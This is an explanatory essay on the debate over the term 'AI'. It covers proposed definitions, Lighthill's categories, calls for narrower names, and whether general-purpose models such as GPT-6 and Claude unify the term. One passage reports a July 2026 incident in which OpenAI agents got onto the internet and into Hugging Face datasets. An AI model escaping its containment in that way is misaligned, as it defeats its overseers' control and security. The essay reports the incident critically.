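Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had raised a related objection in 2007. They argued that if somebody invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had resources to spare. Nor would we call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. *A General Theory of Intelligence* answers that a theory can idealise a thing so far that it loses the feature that made it interesting. A system with unlimited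 resources is a different kind of system, and a limited one won't necessarily come to resemble it as it grows. The rat example doesn't count against Wang's definition, which requires only that resources fall short and doesn't measure intelligence relative to brain size. The powerful computer is a stronger objection. Wang can say that such a machine would still be short of resources as long as people kept giving it harder tasks, but then the shortage depends on the tasks as much as on the machine.

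Wang's writings also suggest answers to most of the other critics. He could class the bee's navigation as instinct. He also said that shortage characterises a system's overall situation and need not apply to every task, so the composer may still qualify by adapting to the problems of composition. On heuristics, Wang accepts that every step in a computer follows an algorithm. But unlike the driver, who follows the same rule on every trip, his reasoning program, NARS, chooses and combines these steps afresh for each problem. It may treat the same question differently the second time because its memory has changed.

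Wang is milder about Stone's main worry than a reader might expect. He concludes that no working definition is simply wrong and that researchers may use "AI" as they like, as long as they say what they mean by it.

### Learning and going beyond the program

A more common way to restrict the term is to require learning. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has described AI as systems that learn or otherwise go beyond what people programmed them to do. In 2018, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Mariarosaria Taddeo defined it as a growing resource of interactive, autonomous and self-learning agency, which lets machines do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. Floridi thinks these machines act successfully without being intelligent.

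Floridi and Jeff Sanders had defined some of this vocabulary precisely in 2004. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without an outside prompt, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes. A thermostat is interactive. To be adaptable, it would have to change its own control rule after detecting, say, that the room always overheats on sunny mornings.

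The distinction between learned and hand-written rules matters in practice because nobody writes a learned rule down in advance. Suppose a simple spam filter counts words in mail that people have already sorted, and finds "invoice" in 40% of the spam and 5% of the ordinary mail. If the two kinds of mail are equally common, a new message containing that word is spam with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. The programmer wrote the counting procedure but never wrote a rule about invoices. Predicting what the filter will do therefore requires knowing which mail it was trained on as well as what the programmer wrote.

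Some definitions of intelligence also support restricting the term. Xu's *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) calls adaptation or learning indispensable to intelligence. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) goes further and measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that measure, a program that plays excellent chess because its makers built in enormous amounts of chess knowledge may be barely intelligent.

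However, "learns" can mean either that learning produced the system or that the system keeps learning afterward. Most spam filters and chatbots learn in the first sense, and whether they also learn in the second depends on how engineers run them.

### The full scope of human intelligence

Maurice Wilkes, who led the construction of EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, wrote in 1992 that "artificial intelligence" originally meant a machine with the full scope of human intelligence, which had been Turing's dream. In his view, people had since stretched the term to cover programs that would otherwise have looked like ordinary progress in computing. People who say that AI doesn't exist yet are probably using the term in a sense close to the original one he described.

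The argument for restricting the term is appealing because "artificial intelligence" implies an intelligence, so it seems wrong to apply it to a program that arranges computer parts. Wang supports some of the history behind this argument. He writes that early researchers clearly aimed at computers comparable with the human mind, and that the mainstream settled for "smart tools" after several ambitious projects failed.

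As a claim about the word, however, it is only partly right. The Dartmouth proposal's goal was to simulate every feature of intelligence, and the title of Minsky's survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, implied that artificial intelligence was still some way off. But the seven problems on the proposal's list were mostly separate abilities, and Samuel's 1962 survey already used the name for existing work. The founders used the name both for the distant goal, which is the use Wilkes remembered, and for the modest programs they wrote on the way to it.

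### Six systems judged by each criterion

The table below applies the four tests to six systems. Floridi's column shows whether the system's rules change through its own use, and Gebru's shows whether it learned or otherwise goes beyond its programming. The spam filter and the language model both stopped training before anyone began to use them.

| System | Wang | Floridi | Gebru | Wilkes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
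| Steam governor | No | No | No | No |
| Airliner's autopilot | No | No | No | No |
| Rule-based expert system | No | No | No | No |
| Brute-force chess program | No | No | Arguable | No |
| Trained spam filter | No | No | Yes | No |
| Large language model with frozen weights | Partly | Only within a conversation | Yes | Disputed |

The governor fails every test because its response to a given speed is fixed. The autopilot's failure is less obvious because it revises its estimate of the aircraft's position whenever a new signal arrives, which looks like learning from experience. But the rule for revising the estimate stays as the engineers wrote it, and nobody can give the autopilot a new kind of task in mid-flight.

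The expert system's row may surprise anyone who remembers the 1980s, when such programs were the best-known AI products. XCON improved over the years because DEC's staff kept adding rules, not because the program learned.

A brute-force chess program meets half of Wang's condition. The rules give it complete information about the game, but it doesn't have time to search to the end, so its resources are insufficient. It fails the other half because it doesn't adapt. If you beat it with a trap today, it will fall into the same trap tomorrow under the same conditions. Gebru's description is harder to apply. The programmers never chose the individual moves, and the program may well beat them, so in one sense it goes beyond what they put in. But in that sense, so does a program that prints the millionth digit of pi when its author doesn't know the digit. Surprising the programmer is therefore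 too weak a test, and Gebru's description works best with learning as its main idea.

Under Floridi's definition, which requires continued learning, the spam filter counts as AI while it updates itself from each day's mail. If an engineer switches off the updates on Monday night, it no longer counts as AI, though it sorts Tuesday's mail exactly as it would have before. Even the updating version would fail Wang's test, because it accepts only one kind of task.

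The language model is the difficult case. Its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, don't change afterward. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that such a model doesn't learn in the conventional machine-learning sense while it produces text, yet can pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions. A chatbot told that "blick" means a red triangle will use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation, but won't retain the meaning in a new one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that changing answers don't show that a model has lastingly changed itself, since a thermostat also responds to the temperature by a rule that never changes.

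Whether the model qualifies on Wang's definition therefore depends on what we call the system. If the system is the file of weights, its ability is constant, and Wang contrasts constant ability with intelligence. If it is the model during one conversation, it adapts within a very short lifetime, because it takes in new facts, including contradictory ones, accepts almost any request that can be put into words, and changes what it does accordingly. The system could also include a store of notes that developers attach to the model. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its weights fixed and saves skills from its experience in an external memory, so the system as a whole learns from its work although the network doesn't.

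Deployed language models seem to adapt partly. If only changes to the weights counted as adaptation, the same standard would imply that a patient whose brain injury prevents new lasting memories has no intelligence, even though the patient can still follow an argument and solve an unfamiliar puzzle. But a person often does the adapting for the model. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls every deployed language model narrow because people must prompt, adjust or retrain it whenever its circumstances change in a way that matters. That objection is strong for a bare model and weaker for an agent that rewrites its own notes.

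Wilkes's test is also inconclusive for the language model. The model can converse about almost anything, which the founders would have counted as a large part of the dream, but "full scope" may also include lasting memory or manual skill. Until somebody lists the required abilities, two people can watch the same model and fill in that cell differently.

### What restricting the term would cost

The main drawback of these tests is that they exclude so many of the systems in the table. Wang's and Floridi's tests both exclude XCON and Deep Blue, and they would also exclude Newell and Simon's theorem prover, the most impressive program at the meeting that launched the field. Wilkes's test excludes everything that anyone called AI in the field's first decades, so a historian who adopted it would have to say, awkwardly, that AI researchers produced no AI in those years. By Wang's own criterion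 of similarity, this counts against all three tests. He can reply that a working definition is meant to guide future research and doesn't have to cover old programs. That is a good reply for his purposes, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to change how they use the term.

No one could force companies to adopt a narrower definition of AI. When the International Astronomical Union voted in 2006 on what counts as a planet, textbooks stopped calling Pluto one because astronomers and publishers were willing to follow the union. AI has no comparable body. A journal can reject papers that don't fit its definition, and a legislature can define the term for a particular statute, but neither can stop a company from printing "AI" on its packaging.

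A restriction that only some people adopt can mislead everyone else. Under Floridi's test, a program that reads hospital scans isn't AI if it stopped learning before it was installed. A hospital manager who accepts the test could tell patients, correctly by that definition, that the hospital's software contains no AI, and most patients would take this to mean that the hospital has no such program.

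Restricting the term works much better within a single paper or laboratory, where the author can state the definition and readers can hold the author to it. Researchers who wanted the old, ambitious meaning back mostly left "AI" to the mainstream and took up "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) instead. Wang, who helped establish that name, explains that the old dream needed "a new brand".

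## The case for replacing the term with narrower names

Some critics think everyone should give up the term "AI", as many AGI researchers did. They want people to name the kind of system they mean, such as a face-matching program or a large language model, and to say what it is for. One clear advantage over a stricter definition of AI is that nobody has to agree on what intelligence is.

### Lighthill's three categories

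The idea of breaking AI up goes back at least to 1972. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research, so it asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion of the field. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and completed *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* in July 1972. The council published it the next year in *Lighthill Report* (1973), along with comments by Michie and three other scientists.

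Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose:

- Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines for specific jobs, such as reading handwriting or translating.
- Category C, the computer-based study of the central nervous system, aimed to explain brains and behaviour. A researcher might simulate part of the cerebellum, a region of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, and compare the simulation with experimental data.
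- Category B, the "bridge" between the other two, consisted of building robots. Lighthill used "robot" for any device or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job. A program that stacks imaginary blocks was a robot in this sense, but a welding machine in a car factory wasn't.

Lighthill thought categories A and C had clear aims but little to do with each other. Work on reading handwriting was closer to the rest of computing, and models of the cerebellum were closer to neurobiology. Researchers in both talked about "learning" and "pattern recognition", but he warned that the shared words made the overlap look bigger than it was. Getting a machine to recognise a face may be nothing like finding out how a brain does it. The case for a single field therefore depended on whether robot-building produced ideas that helped both categories.

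He concluded that it mostly hadn't. General problem-solving programs had disappointed because the number of possibilities grows too fast, and the successful programs relied on detailed human knowledge of one subject. He admired Winograd's SHRDLU but thought its main contribution was to the study of how people use language. He predicted that over the next 25 years each area would grow closer to its own applications, which would "rupture the always fragile unity" of AI research.

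This was about half right. By 1997, vision, robotics and machine learning had their own conferences, as Korf complained. But people kept using the name "artificial intelligence" after the split, and many of these areas later shared a method again when they adopted neural networks.

McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the three categories left out the field's own subject, which he took to be information and problem solving in general, independent of any application and of how animals or people do it. He argued that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Either kind of player also has to pick out the relevant facts from everything it knows.

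Lighthill and McCarthy also disagreed about aircraft. Lighthill pointed out that an automatic landing system based on ordinary control engineering outperformed human pilots, and that the regulator was satisfied it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy accepted this, but noted that the system had radio signals to tell it exactly where it was, and a straight runway with nothing in the way. A machine that had to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road and avoid the cows would need AI. The distinction is useful, but narrower names such as "landing by radio on a clear runway" and "landing by sight on rough ground" express it more informatively than "not AI" and "AI".

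McCarthy conceded that too many papers reported a computer doing something new without explaining how, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. He also conceded that nobody had written a comprehensive review of AI, most likely because the field was confused about its main approaches and achievements.

His argument is a good defence of "AI" as the name of a research field, since someone who studies search or planning in general is neither automating a job nor studying the brain. But it doesn't show that the products of that research belong in one category, and today's critics mostly object to using the name for products.

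### Eleven kinds of "military AI"

The most detailed recent argument for narrower names is *Stop Saying "AI"*, by Wood and colleagues. They sort the systems that armed forces use or are developing under the name "military AI" into eleven groups, whose tasks range from choosing targets to maintaining aircraft and answering emails. They expect to find the same variety in medicine and other fields.

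The main argument for narrower names is that a criticism of one system often fails to apply to another. Clearview AI, for example, compares photographs of faces with a collection that the company says contains 10 billion images. Its system may misidentify some ethnic groups more often than others, which is what many people have in mind when they worry about biased AI. Primer sells software that finds Russian speech in intercepted audio, translates it and summarises it. A speaker's appearance doesn't affect its results, but it might mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. Lavender, which the Israeli military uses, gives people risk scores based on data such as their phone records and how often they move house, and recommends the highest scorers as targets. It may make no more mistakes than the other two, but an officer who accepts its recommendations without checking them has handed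 over the decision about whom to kill.

Software that predicts when aircraft parts will fail raises hardly any ethical questions, but it has the technical problem that the worst failures are missing from its training data, because crashes often destroy the aircraft's records.

Wood and colleagues also look at a South Korean anti-tank missile whose targeting software learned from more than 800,000 images. At 24 to 60 frames a second, that many images would make about four to nine hours of film, and they ask whether that is enough for a weapon. The comparison is a little unfair, because neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, and 800,000 well-chosen pictures may be worth far more than nine hours of footage. Still, testing the missile could answer their question, whereas "military AI" is too broad a category to test.

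They sometimes overstate the differences. They write that the problems of a system that analyses data to support decisions are "entirely distinct" from those of a language model that does office work. But in their own table, all four technical problems listed under decision support also appear under office work: the weaknesses of language models, biased data, damaged data, and a lack of robustness, meaning that a system fails when conditions change. The ethical and legal problems in the table do differ. A decision-support system may help to misidentify a target, while the office software may leave staff less skilled.

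Despite their title, the authors don't want people to stop saying "AI" altogether. They concede that the broadest laws may need an umbrella term to set their scope, and they adopted a definition of AI themselves before starting the survey. Their rule is to drop the term as soon as the discussion turns to a particular type of system, use or problem. For people who write policy, they offer a template with four blanks to fill in:

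1. How the systems work, or how developers trained them.
2. What the systems can do.
3. The step in somebody's work at which people use them.
4. Who controls them, and how.

### Whether "AI" refers to anything

Bender is more sceptical, and declines to define artificial intelligence in her 2026 encyclopedia article on the subject. She thinks the term is hard to define because people keep applying it to new things, and because most general definitions depend on human intelligence, which is ill-defined too. A definition that covers any machine doing something only people could do before would include the first mechanical calculators, while one that requires a machine to do everything people can do would exclude every chess program so far.

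Bender instead describes what people do with the idea. In her account, AI is a research field, an approach to cognitive science, a parlour trick, an ideology, and a way to hide human labour, avoid accountability and centralise power. One of her examples is from Albania, whose prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions about public contracts, to prevent corruption. Her argument, which doesn't depend on any definition of AI, is that if these decisions follow mechanical rules, the government could simply automate them. If they require judgement, which she thinks far more likely, then elected politicians are avoiding the job that voters gave them.

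Bender argues that "AI is a way to centralise power" but doesn't think the category exists. She can still make claims about the idea, just as a historian can describe the effects of a belief in witches without believing in witches. Her generalisation is easier to object to where her evidence concerns machines. The electricity that data centres use and the poorly paid people who label training data have a lot to do with large trained models and almost nothing to do with Deep Blue. Here she needs a narrower name herself, and sometimes uses one, as when she attributes the demand for ever bigger data centres to "large models called AI".

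Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental effects of AI, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix wrote *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, which appeared in November 2026 and distinguishes three ways in which the term is indeterminate:

- Referential indeterminacy. There is no one class of things that "AI" consistently picks out. It may mean a method, a model, a product, a whole industry's infrastructure or an imagined future machine, and speakers shift between these without noticing.
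- Conceptual indeterminacy. There are no agreed conditions that something must meet to count as AI.
- Ontological indeterminacy. The things that people call AI may have no common nature, and may belong together only because of history, institutions and marketing.

Luccioni and LaCroix note that none of these kinds of indeterminacy implies the others. The word "weed", for example, has the conceptual and ontological kinds, because dandelions and couch grass share no botanical nature that other plants lack, and gardeners disagree about clover. Yet "pull up the weeds" works as an instruction, because people usually know which plants it refers to in a given garden. Referential indeterminacy, which is close to ambiguity, causes most of the problems.

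Luccioni and LaCroix's best example is about the climate. In 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said the world would use a lot more fossil fuel within four or five years, but that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the methods most useful against climate change, such as those for modelling the climate or finding new materials, are mostly predictive programs far smaller than the models of the leading AI companies. The large language models behind the boom in data centres need far more energy and, they say, have shown little use in climate work. If they are right, Huang is justifying the energy use of one technology by the benefits of another, and his argument would fail if he had to name both.

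They go too far in concluding that policy meant to govern "AI" must fail if the term doesn't refer to a unified class. Noxious weeds aren't a unified class either, yet governments have laws against them that work by listing the species. The example also suggests, though, that such laws depend mostly on the narrower names in the list.

### Tucker's decision

In March 2022 Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school, announced that the centre would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Tucker (2022) wrote in *Artifice and Intelligence* that, whatever scientific hopes the phrase "artificial intelligence" once expressed, it now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize" (quoted in the library blog The Taper). She thought such language helps institutions that want more power, because it discourages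 people from trying to understand the technology.

According to Digital Government Hub's summary, she also asked for exact descriptions of the technical process and the human decisions behind it. For example, "AI flagged the family" might become "the county bought software that scores families from their welfare records, and caseworkers investigate every family above a score that the county chose". The longer sentence includes two decisions that people can challenge.

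Luccioni and LaCroix apply similar reasoning to an incident in July 2026, when agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet and into datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. They argue that talk of "rogue" and "agentic AI" made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the machine. Naming the company corrects that impression, but a full account would still have to describe what the agents did, since their behaviour is part of what went wrong.

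### Two complaints about one term

Critics of the term often mix two complaints, that "AI" covers too many different things and that the word "intelligence" credits machines with more than they have. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025) make both within a few lines. They object to calling everything AI, and they write that headlines about AI conjure up an all-powerful robot that thinks like a person.

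A term can be both vague and flattering. "Superfood", for example, has no exact definition and exaggerates the benefits of foods such as blueberries. Replacing "AI" with names like "image intelligence" and "language intelligence" would make the terms narrower but just as flattering, while using one modest name for everything now called AI would remove the flattery but be just as broad.

Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist and former member of parliament, proposed replacing "AI" with "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. The joke is meant to make questions like "Will AI have feelings?" sound silly by turning them into "Will salami have feelings?" Luccioni and LaCroix object that the acronym makes research in the area sound more systematic than it is. A bigger limitation is that SALAMI covers much the same things as AI, so people could still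 generalize from one product to another, though they might notice the mistake sooner. Decades earlier, Newell and Simon's "complex information processing" also avoided the word "intelligence" without being any narrower.

The management consultant Jonathan Hughes suggests "simulated intelligence" in Ivey Business Journal's *Why it's Time to Retire the Term "Artificial Intelligence"*. He thinks that hype leads companies to invest badly, and he argues that current tools aren't intelligent, because perceiving a problem requires awareness, which they lack. His term is as broad as "artificial intelligence" and keeps the disputed word "intelligence". Simon had also already noticed that "simulated", like "artificial", can mean fake.

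Colin Ashruf, an independent adviser, objects in *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (*Technology and Society*, 2026) that calling a program intelligent implies it is more than a tool. He proposes "adaptive statistical pattern engine" instead. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) uses "probabilistic automation systems" and objects to saying that a chatbot answers questions or makes mistakes. Both phrases are slightly narrower than "AI" because they leave out expert systems and other programs that follow hand-written rules, but they still put spam filters, chatbots and Lavender under one name.

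| Proposal | Narrower than "AI"? | Drops "intelligence"? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the type of system (Wood and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| Describe the process and who decided what (Tucker) | Yes | Yes |
| SALAMI (Quintarelli) | No | Yes |
| "Simulated intelligence" (Ivey Business Journal) | No | No |
| "Adaptive statistical pattern engine" (Technology and Society) | Slightly | Yes |
| "Probabilistic automation systems" (Bender and Inie) | Slightly | Yes |

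The complaint that "artificial intelligence" is too broad is easier to defend than the complaint about the word "intelligence", because it doesn't depend on any view about machine minds. Someone who agrees with Armer that intelligence comes in degrees has no reason to remove the word, and experiments are needed to find out whether it misleads listeners. But even someone who thinks the latest language models are highly intelligent can accept that a statement true of them may be false of a missile.

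Because the term is broad, one system can also gain credibility from another's success. In *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025), Bender asked scientists to stop calling their statistical modelling "AI", arguing that this lent their credibility to Elon Musk and DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. Her reason was political, but the argument applies more widely. If biologists say that AI predicted the shape of a protein, a company that sells AI for screening job applicants looks a little more scientific.

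### A sentence about hospitals

To see what the remedy achieves, take a sentence that might appear in any hospital's policy: "AI in healthcare can be biased, so a human should always check its output." Few people would disagree with it, and it would be hard to find out whether a hospital was following it. Filling in the four blanks of the template for one particular system gives something like this:

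> In this policy, "AI" refers to neural networks trained on X-rays labeled by radiologists to detect collapsed lungs. The hospital uses them to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first. A radiologist reads every X-ray before anyone makes a diagnosis.

The warning can now be more exact. The software may miss collapsed lungs more often in patients who differ from those in its training data, so the hospital should compare the software's miss rates across patient groups.

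Suppose, for example, that 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and that 800 of them belong to groups that were common in the training data. The software detects 95% of those 800 cases (760) but only 80% of the other 200 (160), so it finds 92% overall. A manager who sees only that figure won't know that the software misses one in five patients in the smaller group.

How much harm this does depends on the fourth blank, about control. A radiologist reads every X-ray, so the 40 patients whom the software missed in the smaller group still have their X-rays read, but they wait longer than they should. If the hospital used the same software, with the same accuracy, to clear X-rays that no radiologist would read, those 40 people might be sent home with a collapsed lung.

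Other hospital systems need different warnings:

| System | Likely error | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that puts X-rays in order of urgency | Misses disease more often in some groups of patients | Compare miss rates between groups |
| Language model that drafts discharge letters | Invents or leaves out a detail, such as a dose | The doctor compares the letter with the notes before signing |
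| Hand-written rules that warn about drug interactions | Lacks a recently discovered interaction | A pharmacist keeps the rules up to date |

"A human should always check its output" is reasonable advice for the letters but doesn't help much with the drug warnings, because a doctor who carefully checks every warning still won't see the ones the system failed to give.

The template has no blank for who is responsible, which Tucker would want, or for the hospital, though software that works well in one hospital may work badly in another. Wood and colleagues say they left out such questions of context for lack of space. The template also keeps "AI" as a defined term, and a reader who opens the policy at page twenty will probably take the term in its usual broad sense. "The X-ray software" would be shorter and clearer.

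The technical description is also not always the one that matters. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that a large language model and XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees, can both help detect breast cancer but use vastly different amounts of energy. Someone planning the hospital's electricity supply needs to know which one it is, while a patient would rather know how many tumours each one misses.

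### Whether the narrower names are precise

Most people who give up "AI" use other common labels in its place, and some of these have the same faults.

"Machine learning" covers both a spam filter that counts words and a model with billions of weights. It is also vague, since people disagree about whether it includes fitting a straight line to data, a method more than two centuries old. Ashruf objects to "learning" and "training" for the same reason he objects to "intelligence". He would say that engineers calibrate a program, as a garage calibrates a car's engine control unit. Tucker stopped using both "machine learning" and "AI".

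Specialists can sometimes agree among themselves on sharper boundaries. When businesses began to use machine learning on their records, people confused it with "data mining" and "knowledge discovery in databases". In time, researchers who attended the same conferences agreed to use "knowledge discovery" for the whole process, from collecting the data to interpreting the results, and "data mining" for the step in which an algorithm extracts patterns.

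"Generative AI" usually refers to systems that produce text, images or sound. But a hospital can use a language model to sort incoming emails into urgent and not urgent, which an ordinary classifier could also do. Statisticians also call the word-counting spam filter a generative model, because it models how the words in each kind of mail are generated. "Generative" is therefore ambiguous as well as vague. Ashruf thinks it also overpraises the systems, which he compares to a brush on a spinning wheel that flings paint at a canvas without creating anything. But the splashes are still new, and "generative" need only mean that a system produces something new.

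"Agent" is probably the worst of the three, because it can mean either anything that senses and acts or a language model in a loop. Luccioni and LaCroix add that "agentic" makes a collection of software tools, human labour, security rules and hardware sound like one independent being. So "agent" is open to the same two complaints as "AI", that it covers too much and that it credits the machine with a human quality.

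Stanford Law School's *AI and the Corrosive Effect of Careless Definition* warns against treating "automated decision-making" as another name for AI. A ticket machine that refuses an expired card makes an automated decision, but people don't call it AI.

Even an accurate narrow name may fit only part of a product. MetaConstellation, a platform that the software company Palantir sells to armed forces, combines image recognition, text analysis, fixed rules that trigger alerts, and an interface for asking questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues note that a system may contain a language model without being one.

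Narrower names can prevent most of the false conclusions that people draw from "AI", even if they aren't perfectly precise. "Language model", for example, has borderline cases, but a reader who sees it can rule out missiles, thermostats and Deep Blue.

### When many systems share a risk

The strongest objection to replacing the term is that some problems are common to many systems. The table by Wood and colleagues lists reliability or robustness as a technical problem for all eleven groups, and biased data for seven. A general who received eleven reports, each about one kind of system, might mistake a shared weakness for unrelated faults.

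Testing a missile differs in its details from testing a document search, as supporters of narrower names could point out, but some advice holds for both. Anyone who buys a system that learned from data should test it on cases that weren't in the data, and test it again when conditions change. The X-ray software may get worse when the hospital buys a new scanner, and the maintenance software may get worse when an enemy changes tactics.

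This advice needs a general name, but "systems trained on data" fits better than "AI" because it covers the cases where the advice applies and leaves out the hand-written drug warnings. Other common risks also arise outside AI. People trust automated advice too readily whether it comes from a neural network or a simple formula. Bender cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 gave four reasons why it is hard to hold anyone responsible for software: many people have a hand in it, its makers deny liability in the licences, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people blame the computer. All four apply to a payroll program, so a warning about responsibility that mentions only AI would leave out most of the software that causes the problem.

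So the critics' advice to be specific needs a qualification. The name used in a warning should cover every system the warning applies to and as few others as possible, and that name will sometimes be broader than "AI".

Naming systems by their purpose can hide what they have in common. Suppose a hospital buys one product to draft letters, another to summarise X-ray reports and a third to answer patients' questions, and follows the critics' advice by listing them under three different names. All three send their text to the same language model, so when its developer releases a new version, all three may start making the same new mistake on the same day. Staff reading the list would have no reason to look for a connection. Products like these are the hardest cases for Bender's claim that the technologies people call AI are all separate systems, each built for its own purpose.

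## Whether general-purpose models give the term a single meaning

Programs that play chess, translate or match faces used to be separate products, and Bender wrote in 2026 that this is still true of everything people call AI. The opposing view is that since about 2023 one trained model has been able to write code, prove theorems and answer medical questions. "AI" could then mean models of that kind, as "car" means one kind of machine that many companies make. General-purpose models would first have to do most of the jobs that people now call AI, and people would have to use the term almost only for those models.

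### One model in several fields

The large language model GPT-6 Astra is a good example of such range. Its maker, OpenAI, reports record scores on a set of mathematics and science tests. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, compared with 78.5% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has done original work in computer science. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. The method uses no randomness, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in a passage Scott Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking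 wine in my kitchen* (2026).

Anthropic's models have a similar range. The company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years.

Protein design is a harder test, because biologists already had good specialised tools for it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein binds to. Designing one that binds to a chosen target involves proposing a shape, finding a chain that will fold into it, and picking which candidates to make in a laboratory. Biologists usually use different models for these steps, such as RFdiffusion for proposing shapes.

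OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that the company's general models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site Phoenix describes one case in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Asked for a small protein that binds to the receptor IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit.

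The laboratory tested 322 of GPT-6.2's designs against five targets, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound, including at least one for each target. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, but the two figures come from separate experiments and may not be comparable. GPT-6.2 did only part of the work, since specialised models supplied the amino acid chains and helped choose which designs to test.

In a second experiment, the models rewrote the parts of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind to a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines, 179 still bound their targets. In MotifBench, a computer-only test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8% for the specialised program RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below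 RFdiffusion. On that test, the claim that "AI designs proteins better than specialised software" was therefore true of one OpenAI model and false of another in the same month.

### The specialised tools behind a general model

General models can also produce results by running other people's software. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, explains that Claude used a range of specialised models, including a newer version of RFdiffusion. Anthropic gave it instructions of about 30,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) on which tools to use and when, and which scores to trust. Horsman thinks the real advance is that someone who isn't a protein designer can now run such a project in ordinary language.

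The user deals only with Claude, which brings in other models for specialised work, much as a building contractor brings in a plumber and an electrician. If a newspaper reports that AI designed the protein, "AI" refers to a language model, at least seven specialised models and a long set of instructions. This combination is hardly a single kind of technology, even though it is offered as one service.

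In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (December 2026), Ouyang disputes the idea that specialised models are dying out. He accepts that general models now beat the best automated methods from the early years of CASP, a long-running contest to predict protein shapes. But their training included a great deal of biological data. When he tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 with controls for memorisation, he concluded that it was remembering proteins rather than working out their shapes.

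Ouyang's conclusion matters a lot to biologists but less to the meaning of "AI", because a single model that remembers proteins, court cases and theorems still covers several fields. Recall does weaken the case for calling the model general if "general" means able to deal with problems unlike anything in the training data. The network algorithm is better evidence for that kind of generality, since nobody had found one before.

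Some products are both general and specialised. OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research that combines the coding and tool use of the company's general model, GPT-5.5, with greater ability in subjects such as medicinal chemistry and genomics. Calling Rosalind a separate invention, as Bender's account suggests, would be odd, but its buyers still get a model made for one industry.

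### Software that still does one job

Many systems that people call AI don't use language models. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used the software found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but that difference could be due to chance. The software reads mammograms but can't draft a letter or answer a question about diet.

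Number plate readers, which most of the researchers surveyed by Krafft and colleagues counted as AI, are just as specialised. So are many recommendation systems, such as those that suggest a film because people with similar habits watched it. There is often no good reason to replace such software with a general model. A roadside camera has to read each plate cheaply and almost instantly, and a general model's other abilities would not help it do that.

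General-purpose models therefore do not meet the first condition. They now do some of the work that separate programs once did, and they can operate other programs, but a lot of useful AI still works without them.

General-purpose models justify some generalisations that critics of the term object to, such as expecting the same fault in several hospital products that run on one language model. But success in one field doesn't guarantee success in another, even for a single model. GPT-6.2 has helped to solve a problem that computer scientists had worked on for decades, yet an older specialised program narrowly beat it on MotifBench.

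### Chatbots as the everyday meaning

The second condition is that people use "AI" for general-purpose models and little else. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, a writer whose remark was posted on Willison's blog said that people now took "AI" to mean generative models, whereas before it had mostly meant deep learning, especially for images. The older methods were still in use, the writer said, but popular culture had fallen in love with something else. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whom Language Log quotes, thinks generative AI may be most people's introduction to AI. If so, most people are not narrowing an older meaning, because they never learned one.

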